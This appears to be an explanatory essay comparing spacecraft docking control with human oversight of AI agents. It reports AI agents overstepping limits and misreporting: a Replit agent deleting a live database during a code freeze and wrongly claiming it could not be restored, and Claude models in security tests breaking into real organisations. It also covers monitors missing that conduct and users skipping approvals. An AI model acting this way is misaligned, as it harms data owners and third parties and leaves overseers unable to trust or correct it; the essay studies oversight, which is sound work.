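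The contribution of the manual flying is harder to judge. In Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024), Wilmore praised the ship's precision and said it came in "right down the middle" despite the lost thrusters. But that final stretch was automatic, and Boeing was promoting its own ship. The investigators found that manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the shutdowns, which counters the suspicion that the crew had overworked the thrusters. No pilot could have moved the ship forward without those thrusters. On this evidence, most of the credit belongs to the people who got them working again while a pilot kept the ship under control.

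NASA sent Starliner home empty that September, and its crew returned on a Dragon in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because the ship had lost manoeuvrability near the station and because of the cost.

Starliner had lost thrusters on both of its uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Isaacman said that investigators had often stopped short of the underlying cause or accepted the problem as an unexplained anomaly. The Soviet designers' best argument for automation was that it allowed uncrewed tests, but a test makes the next flight safer only if engineers find out why things went wrong.

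### Why NASA still requires manual control

*NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating* (NASA, 2023) repeats, unchanged from an older directive, the conditions that a spacecraft must meet before it carries people. One condition is that the crew must be able to control the ship's flight path and attitude by hand. Choosing from a menu of automatic guidance options isn't enough, because the crew must be able to fly any path that the ship can physically follow.

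The preferred design is a separate control system that bypasses the failed one entirely. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and give commands directly to the flight control system. The Apollo lander, whose commander steered through the computer, would have met that minimum.

NASA justifies manual control as a means of survival, because a crew whose guidance has failed must still be able to get away from the station or point the ship correctly for the journey home. This argument doesn't depend on pilots docking better than computers, so a long run of automatic successes doesn't weaken it. NASA also says that crews improve a system's performance in many situations, but it offers no measurements for that broader claim.

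The document also says that manual control cannot be safe or accurate without displays, video, instruments or windows that show the pilot what is happening. Tsibliyev's equipment in 1997 would have failed this requirement. A ship with no failures must also handle well enough to earn one of the top three scores on the ten-point scale that test pilots use.

Other rules assign control according to how much time there is.

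- **Override.** The crew must be able to override high-level automation, unless the change to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.
- **Launch.** Pilots need not have manual control in the lower atmosphere, where a small departure from the planned path could break up the rocket. If the rocket is about to fail, the ship must start its escape automatically, because a person may be too slow.
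- **Uncrewed visitors.** When an empty ship approaches a crewed one, the crew must be able to watch its path and at least tell it to stop, continue or break away.

The last rule asks for much less than steering. The ATV's crew controls would have satisfied it.

### China, India and Russia

China gave its crews both methods from the start. In November 2011 the uncrewed Shenzhou 8 docked automatically with a small space laboratory, Tiangong-1, then backed off and docked again. Shenzhou 9 carried the first crew to the laboratory in June 2012 and also docked automatically. Six days later the crew undocked the ship, and Liu Wang docked it again by hand.

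Automatic docking has since become the normal method for China's crews, but they keep a manual backup. In January 2022, astronauts on China's current station practised steering a cargo ship by remote control, much as cosmonauts do with TORU. Automatic docking also lets a ship arrive without a pilot on board. In November 2025, after apparent debris damage to a window made one crew's ship unfit for the journey home, China sent up Shenzhou 22 with empty seats, and it docked by itself.

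India made its first docking on 16 January 2025, with two satellites of about 220 kilograms each. The mission, called SpaDeX, carried no crew. Controllers on the ground postponed the docking twice, and once brought the satellites to within 3 metres of each other and then moved them apart. On the day they docked, the satellites first held at 3 metres. For the second docking, in April, controllers let them close the last 15 metres without a pause.

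| Spacecraft | How it began | Later practice | What people can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATV | Approach to 11 m and retreat | Five automatic dockings | Hold, retreat or abort |
| Crew Dragon | Uncrewed docking, then a short manual test | Automatic | Hold, retreat, abort or steer |
| Shenzhou | Two uncrewed dockings, then one of each kind with a crew | Automatic | Steer as a backup |
| SpaDeX | Docking after a hold at 3 m | Docking without that hold | Send commands from the ground |

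In each of these programmes, people gave up control in steps, after flights they could watch and interrupt. They usually kept some way to intervene even when the automatic system had a good record. This doesn't prove that the caution was necessary, since nobody flew the same ships without it. But DART skipped these steps. Nobody could intervene on its first flight, and it made the kind of mistakes that a supervised trial could have revealed with little harm.

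Russia has the longest experience of automatic docking and still needs manual control as a backup. When Progress MS-33 arrived with a failed antenna in March 2026, planners had the automatic system bring the ship to 200 metres from the station, and Sergey Kud-Sverchkov steered it from there, according to NASA's *Cargo Headed to Station, Week Begins with Science Prep and Maintenance* (2026). He and his crewmate Sergei Mikaev had trained on TORU, the manual docking system, the day before.

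Mission planners returned to automatic docking for the next Progress, with two cosmonauts on watch (NASA, *Crew Awaits Space Cargo Delivery and Works Advanced Life Science*, 2026). Deliveries have continued since, most recently with Progress MS-36 on 26 November (РИА Новости, *Грузовик "Прогресс МС-36" пристыковался к МКС*, 2026).

Cosmonauts also keep practising manual docking in case the automatic system fails again. Jin (2026), in *Если автоматика подведёт* ("If the automation fails"), reports that two cosmonauts preparing for NASA's Crew-13 mission each practised four manual Progress dockings that August, at different ports. Regular practice like this addresses part of Bainbridge's objection about fading skills.

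### Orion and the next Moon flights

NASA's newest crewed ship, Orion, has not yet docked. On Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon, the crew flew Orion by hand near the rocket stage it had just separated from. The stage had no docking port, only targets to aim at.

Orion turned round automatically and stopped about 90 metres from the stage. Victor Glover then took the hand controller and moved in to about 9 metres, backed off, and repeated the exercise with a target on the side of the stage. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) quotes him calling the ship "very precise", although it rolled very slowly. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update* reports that the ship made an automatic burn to move away after about 70 minutes.

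Later in the flight, Christina Koch and Jeremy Hansen spent 41 minutes trying two thruster modes in deep space, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 4*. Starlust's *Artemis II mission update* reports that managers cancelled a third session to make room for a propulsion system test. The two completed sessions are good evidence that Orion responds well to a pilot when everything works. They did not test how Orion behaves at contact or whether its automatic system can dock.

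Those tests will come with Artemis III, which NASA has redesigned as a 2027 flight in Earth orbit. According to plans Astronomy described in May 2026, Orion will dock with SpaceX's Starship lander and possibly Blue Origin's Blue Moon, a year before Artemis IV attempts a landing. If a docking goes wrong, the crew can get home from Earth orbit within hours, but the return from lunar orbit would take days.

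## How far does docking resemble an irreversible action by an AI agent?

When Orion docks with a lander in Earth orbit, its crew will be able to stop or back away until the last moments of the approach. An AI agent's work can also stay reversible until a late step. An agent tidying a company's records may read files and draft commands for hours without harming anything, then run one command that permanently erases data.

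The comparison is strongest at that last step. In both cases, a long preparation that people can mostly interrupt or repeat leads to a short action that may do permanent damage. A machine can perform that action faster or more precisely than a person, so someone has to decide who gives final permission and what that person will know when giving it. Spacecraft designers have worked on this problem for sixty years and developed hold points, automatic aborts and independent sensors. Designers of AI agents could adopt similar safeguards without first settling whether people or machines are better in general.

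### Lessons from other vehicles

David Mindell, the historian of Apollo's computer, based his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves* on 40 years of examples from spaceflight, undersea exploration and aviation, according to MIT News' *Robots and us*. He concluded that engineers in each field had often promised full automation, yet the most advanced vehicles still had a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network". For instance, scientists had expected submersibles to explore the sea floor alone, but as communications improved, the vehicles proved more effective with some human contact. Mindell thought Apollo's computer had helped NASA get closer to "the perfect 5" on a ten-point scale of automation that he took from the engineer Thomas Sheridan.

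Docking fits part of this argument. According to Quional's review on a personal blog, the book rejects a "myth of linear progress" from direct control to full autonomy. The Soviet programme didn't follow that path either, but moved back and forth between pilots and automatic systems. However, having a person "somewhere in the network" is such a loose test that even Europe's ATV passes it, because the station's crew could order the ship to retreat, although nobody aboard could steer it.

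Mindell's forecast about cars has fared worse. He predicted that Google's fully driverless approach would not be the most successful. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries paying passengers without a driver in the car, though remote staff can advise its cars.

Mindell's evidence is about vehicles, and his examples can't by themselves justify applying it to a software command. The publisher of his earlier *Digital Apollo* does describe that book as having implications for "any venture in which human roles seem threatened by automated systems", including desk work.

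Researchers who study AI agents have borrowed more directly from aviation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites a 2024 article by Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz on what designers of AI assistants can learn from aviation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses air traffic control as an example of how to organise oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes up Bainbridge's argument about fading skills and concludes that "Oversight degrades the overseer". These lessons are about the people who supervise, while the comparison with docking is about the moment before a step that nobody can undo, so it needs to be tested separately.

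### Seven differences

| | Docking | AI agent | Case for human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A known port, with stated limits | Often an open-ended request | Stronger |
| Error | Metres and degrees | Often a matter of judgement | Stronger, but people are a less reliable check |
| Time for the last step | Often a minute or more | Often milliseconds | Stronger for approval, weaker for supervision |
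| Frequency | One event at a time | Up to thousands a day | Weaker |
| Retreat | Usually possible until contact | Depends on backups | Stronger only where there is none |
| Surroundings | Known physics | New situations | Somewhat stronger |
| Possible fault | Malfunction | Malfunction or a wrong aim | Much stronger |

A docking computer has a port to aim for and set limits on speed and angle. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix an app usually leaves out most of what matters, such as which data the agent must not touch. That person is the best judge of what the request meant, but the agent should ask them early. If they first see the work at the final command, they may not be able to tell whether it serves the original purpose.

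**Error.** Engineers with the same display will agree on whether a ship is 10 centimetres off centre, but managers may disagree about whether an agent should send a customer a stern letter, which no instrument can settle. A person should answer for a decision like that, though the outcome may then depend on who is on duty. Other agent actions are easier to check. A program can count the records that a command would delete and block the command if the count exceeds a limit, much as Progress broke off its approach when a parameter went out of range.

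A ship approaching Mir took about 50 seconds to cover the last 10 metres, while an AI agent's deletion of data can finish before anyone sees that it has started. A supervisor with a stop button would then be too late, but could still prevent the deletion if the agent needed approval first. A spacecraft uses propellant while it waits and may pass out of radio contact, whereas an agent can usually wait overnight for an answer with almost no downside, unless the delay itself does harm, as during an attack on a computer network.

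Spacecraft dock far less often than an AI agent might act. The Shuttle docked with space stations 45 times in 16 years. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day that might need approval, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each. The reviews would take more than eight hours a day without a break. At that rate, human approval of every action is impractical, even if there are good reasons for it.

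Frequent actions also provide evidence that docking never could. By the earlier formula for runs of successes, 3,000 in a row would put the lower bound on the success rate at

0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 99.9%.

The agent could reach that number in three days. But a 0.1% failure rate would still mean one failure a day, and copies of the same AI model may share a hidden flaw, just as Progress ships of the same design could.

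A ship that docks properly can undock again, so docking does permanent harm only if there is a collision. A deletion by an AI agent can do permanent harm even when the command works exactly as its designers intended, so checking that the machine works properly is not enough to prevent this.

On the other hand, an agent can usually avoid an irreversible action by doing nothing, which wasn't safe for Starliner when it lost thrusters near the station. Engineers can also make some actions reversible by keeping backups or by holding deleted data for a week before erasing it. A mistake then wastes some hours of work, so the case for human approval is much weaker than it is for publishing a secret, which no backup can undo.

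**Surroundings.** The same equations of orbital motion applied to Gemini and Crew Dragon, and engineers could test both spacecraft's systems against them. An AI agent on the internet may meet situations that nobody thought to test. Mindell warns that engineers design their tests around the events they can imagine, according to MIT News's summary of his Forbes article on Apollo 11's software and driverless cars. People sometimes notice that a plan no longer fits, as Starliner's controllers did. But unfamiliar situations confuse people too, as when the Gemini 8 crew blamed the wrong spacecraft for their spin. This difference therefore adds only moderate support for human control.

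A damaged antenna can give the Kurs automatic docking system bad measurements or none, but Kurs can't pursue a goal that its designers never gave it. Developers can't yet rule this out for AI agents. They call it misalignment when a model's behaviour departs from what they intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, so their agreement carries less weight than it would after a full investigation.

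The most important of the seven differences is that an AI model might behave differently when it detects a test, which a docking computer can't do. A long run of good results is therefore stronger evidence that a docking computer works than that an AI model does. The person in charge of an AI agent needs information that doesn't come from the agent, as well as the power to refuse.

### A deleted database

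In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code, a practice known as vibe coding. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July, his eighth day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

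Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, when the agent deleted the app's live database. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

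| Docking | Replit equivalent | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold point | The code freeze, and a rule to show changes first | No software enforced them |
| Range reading | A check of what the database contained | The result looked empty |
| Contact | The deletion | It reached live data, because tests used the same database |
| Abort | Refusing the command beforehand, or restoring the data afterwards | The agent didn't ask first, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data |

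The hold point was the weakest part. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, and adds that Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze. A Soyuz holding 150 metres from Mir stayed there until someone keyed in a command, but Lemkin's freeze depended on the agent it was supposed to restrain. The deletion could go ahead without his approval, so he wasn't in the loop, though he may have thought he was.

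The agent's equivalent of a range reading is harder to reconstruct. According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had assumed its command would be safe. If so, it resembles Soyuz 15, which sped up because of a wrong distance reading. But a language model generates such an explanation when asked, and the explanation need not describe what led to the command. The word "panicked" is especially doubtful as evidence. It is still reasonable to think the agent misread the database, because SaaStr also describes the empty results.

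The agent was wrong about recovery. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns a project to an earlier state and also reverses database changes. Lemkin wrote in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database that he tried a rollback and it worked. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. SaaStr says the agent's false report nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin later told Nolan that he should have challenged it.

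The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin believed otherwise for a while because he relied on the agent to tell him whether he could undo it. DART's collision avoidance failed for a similar reason. It used the same navigation data as the system it was meant to check.

An approver can catch an agent's mistake only by knowing something that the agent has missed or ignored. An approval button might not have been enough for Lemkin, because he didn't know that the test version of his app used the live database. If the agent had shown him the command, he might have taken it for a harmless change to test data and approved it.

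Replit's main remedy, automatically separating test databases from live ones, did not depend on anyone's attention. In announcing the change, Masad said it would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. SFist (2025) reports that he also promised better rollback and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit added a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, though SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. For this accident, separating the databases was a better safeguard than asking for approval, because even if a confused agent and a confused user had agreed on the same bad command, it would not have touched the live data.

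### Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

The Replit agent seems to have misread one database. In 2026 several Claude models misjudged whether their surroundings were real. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three cases. In September Anthropic added a fourth and examined the models' behaviour more closely.

All four incidents began as security exercises in which a model had to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of data. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, models entered real organisations' systems.

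Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions. It put a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes these machines belonged to security companies that test new software. The model then used one company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database.

Throughout the run, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation, and it clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only 1% of its actions. But when the researchers later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

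The researchers replayed parts of the runs with small changes to find out what would have stopped the models. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the target was real | At one point, it acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was on the public internet | It abandoned its original route every time, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
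| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acted | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It still engaged the company's system in 67%, against 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | It engaged the system in 23%, mostly to read data |

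A better range reading would probably have saved DART, because its program was designed to back away from a satellite that was too close. With Mythos 5, by contrast, stronger evidence changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but had little effect on what it did. Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, but it assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the exercise. An agent that acts on other people's property needs to know whether it has permission, which no docking sensor has to measure.

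The reminder's declining effect is also relevant to Lemkin's eleven warnings. The experiment shows that an instruction can become less effective after only a few more steps of an agent's own work. It doesn't explain what happened to Lemkin, because Replit's agent was a different system. Unlike such an instruction, a hold point in a spacecraft's software doesn't weaken as the flight goes on.

Two of the incidents also involved the equivalent of an abort. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of a separate configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into an outside system. A working exit might have prevented the break-in without any human decision.

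Further replays with an internal research model support this idea. When the researchers gave it a command for leaving an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. In the original run it had no such command, attacked a real company and stopped only on recognising the company's name. That was lucky. When the researchers replayed the run from there, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it the same independent chance, it would stop within 100 actions in

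1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of cases. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the model might continue indefinitely.

People disagree about whether to blame the models or the tests. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models showed biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still believed that a properly isolated test would have prevented the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the supply of evaluations, because the same outside partner built all four exercises. These explanations are compatible, since the configuration mistake gave the models access to real systems, but what they did with that access depended on the models themselves.

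A configuration mistake can't be the full explanation, however. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model still went beyond the intended exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

None of this proves that the models had hidden goals. In its September assessment, Anthropic found that they kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and didn't conceal what they had done. They pursued the right task by unacceptable means, which is somewhere between a malfunction and a wrong aim. Anthropic has an interest in a mild interpretation, but it published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for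 a model to believe something.

In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was lower for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 (31%) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (33%). But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results give little idea of how often they would do the same on the real internet.

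A human supervisor would not necessarily have caught the original mistake, because the people who set up the exercises also believed that the exercises had no internet connection. A supervisor who shared that belief could easily have read the model's reasoning and agreed that the internet was a simulation. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors made this error when the researchers tested it on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it was given only the instructions, actions and results.

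## How well do people supervise AI agents in practice?

Most supervision of AI agents is routine. For example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, and every few minutes the agent asks permission to run a command or change a file. The software logs the answers, so the companies that make coding agents know how often people approve these requests. But to learn whether people approve requests they should reject, researchers have to plant a harmful request or a hidden error and see who notices.

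### Approving and interrupting

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required approval before each command or file change, but users could turn approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with about 750. Experienced users had shifted from approving each action towards monitoring the agent and interrupting it. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times.

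Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent. The figures don't show how well they monitor it, because nobody knows how many interruptions were needed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7%, they waited for it to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They were clearly paying attention, but they mostly objected after the agent had acted, which works when the agent can rewrite its code but is too late when it has deleted data.

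Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions by agents its customers had built on Claude, and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the sampled actions. Both figures are rough, because Claude made these judgements and Anthropic had only a limited view of its customers' systems. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, which people could review far more carefully than the whole sample.

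Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. The 97% rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed approvals or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, who use its Codex agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python" without asking, which allows it to run any program written in that language.

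People who check an agent's code don't necessarily check its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI-written code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of an incident or a worrying practice often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These findings are based on volunteers' reports of their own habits.

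### Spotting a harmful request

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. An AI classifier, the program that approves actions in Claude Code's "auto mode", blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked to 943.

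Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. As requests pile up, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which engineers call approval fatigue.

A careful engineer would probably do better than 13.6%. The testers had none of their own data at risk, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because the setting stayed the same throughout. However, the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

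Reviewers do better with more information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half the requests were harmful, often because of something the agent had done earlier. In one scenario, a user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Each volunteer reviewed the requests on one of four displays.

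| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

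Reviewers approved fewer than half as many harmful requests with the fullest display as with the short description, but they took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Spelling out the consequence had an uncertain benefit, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, in a session of only 20 minutes.

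Poor information also contributes to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to approve everything. In 31, the approval request didn't give users enough information to judge the action, such as when a routine-looking command ran a script whose contents they couldn't see.

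### Approval fatigue in numbers

Suppose that an agent sends 200 requests a day and one of them is harmful. The reviewer has time to read 40 with care, chooses them without regard to risk, and waves the rest through. Careful reading catches a harmful request 90% of the time, and waving through never does. The chance that the harmful request passes is

1 − (40/200 × 0.9) = 82%.

Now a program sorts the requests by risk, and the reviewer reads the 40 that it ranks highest. If the harmful request is among them 90% of the time, the chance that it passes is

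1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19%.

The reviewer reads the same amount in both cases. Over 20 working days, the expected number of harmful requests that get through falls from about 16 to about 4.

Trębacz and colleagues' AI reviewer refused 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, close to the 90% assumed for the sorting program. The 90% assumed for the human reader is optimistic, because Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped 76% of harmful requests with the best display and 45% with the plainest. The next table shows what would happen at those two lower rates.

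| Share of harmful requests that careful reading catches | Chance of passing, unsorted | Chance of passing, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 19% |
| 76% | 85% | 32% |
| 45% | 91% | 60% |

Sorting helps most when the reader can recognise harm. But it also means the reader has no chance of seeing a harmful request that the program ranks as safe. A program that evaluated each request separately would make this mistake with the auditor's file.

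Developers of coding agents already sort actions this way. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. Each of the other 720 would once have interrupted the user. Instead, an AI reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found another way to proceed after four of the refusals, and the other three requests went to a person. At 30 seconds per request, that person would spend a minute and a half on reviews instead of six hours.

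Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a similar system at the coding-tool company Cursor interrupts users in about 7% of chats. These figures measure how much attention the companies have saved, but they don't measure how much harm the companies have prevented.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they will look more closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on an AI reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

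The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than individual approval did, by 20 percentage points. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Eighteen actions are too few to test fatigue, so the experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding. But individual approval did at least as well as the AI reviewer, which suggests that the large gap Anthropic found between people and machines came partly from its long, low-stakes sessions.

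### Finding errors in finished work

A reviewer may have to judge completed work instead of a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, but participants had been warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

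Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing one charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced revealing evidence but misread it.

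People who found the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, nearly twice the 5.8 minutes spent by those who didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, people supervising an agent that nearly always works will be least alert when it fails.

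Experts can also follow bad advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a supposed AI gave radiologists wrong readings of mammograms. Their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and it fell less among the more experienced radiologists.

### Do a person and an AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence, but it is now partly out of date because it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments and measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A person with an AI did better than a person alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

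People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

In one set of experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone at identifying birds (90% correct, against 81% for people and 73% for the AI), but worse than the AI alone at detecting fake hotel reviews (69%, against 73% for the AI and 55% for people). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. On average, combining people with AI led to losses in tasks that involved choosing between options, and to a gain too small to distinguish from zero in tasks that involved creating something.

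Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but a newer analysis by the same three researchers suggests that the loss persists with generative AI. The earlier analysis had left open the possibility that the loss was disappearing, because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, it found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) examined 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. A person with an AI again did better than a person alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The combination did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

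AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so few can have used the models of late 2026.

Neither analysis settles whether a person should approve irreversible actions, because average performance treats a trivial mistake like a disastrous one. Suppose that 1 request in 200 is harmful. Approving everything would be right 99.5% of the time. Reviewers who behaved like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the best display would be right only 86% of the time, because they would refuse many harmless requests, but they would stop three-quarters of the harmful ones. They would wrongly refuse about 37 harmless requests for each harmful one they stopped. That is a bad trade if the harm is a few minutes of lost work, and a good one if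 it is the loss of a company's only copy of its records. (Reviewers who seldom saw a harmful request would probably refuse fewer of both kinds.)

### What successful reviewers had to go on

People do prevent harm, and they seem to do it most reliably when they can compare the agent's action with something they already know. For example, the person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it, while an AI reviewer has to infer it.

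Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of a classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Some were included because an employee had refused them at the time. The version tested missed 17% of the 52. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite a project's shared history. Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

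Users may also reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests because they know what they want and can compare a plan with it, whereas a command is often cryptic. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than errors in the plan. Still, developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* likewise found that developers begin overseeing agents during configuration and planning, well before there is a command to approve.

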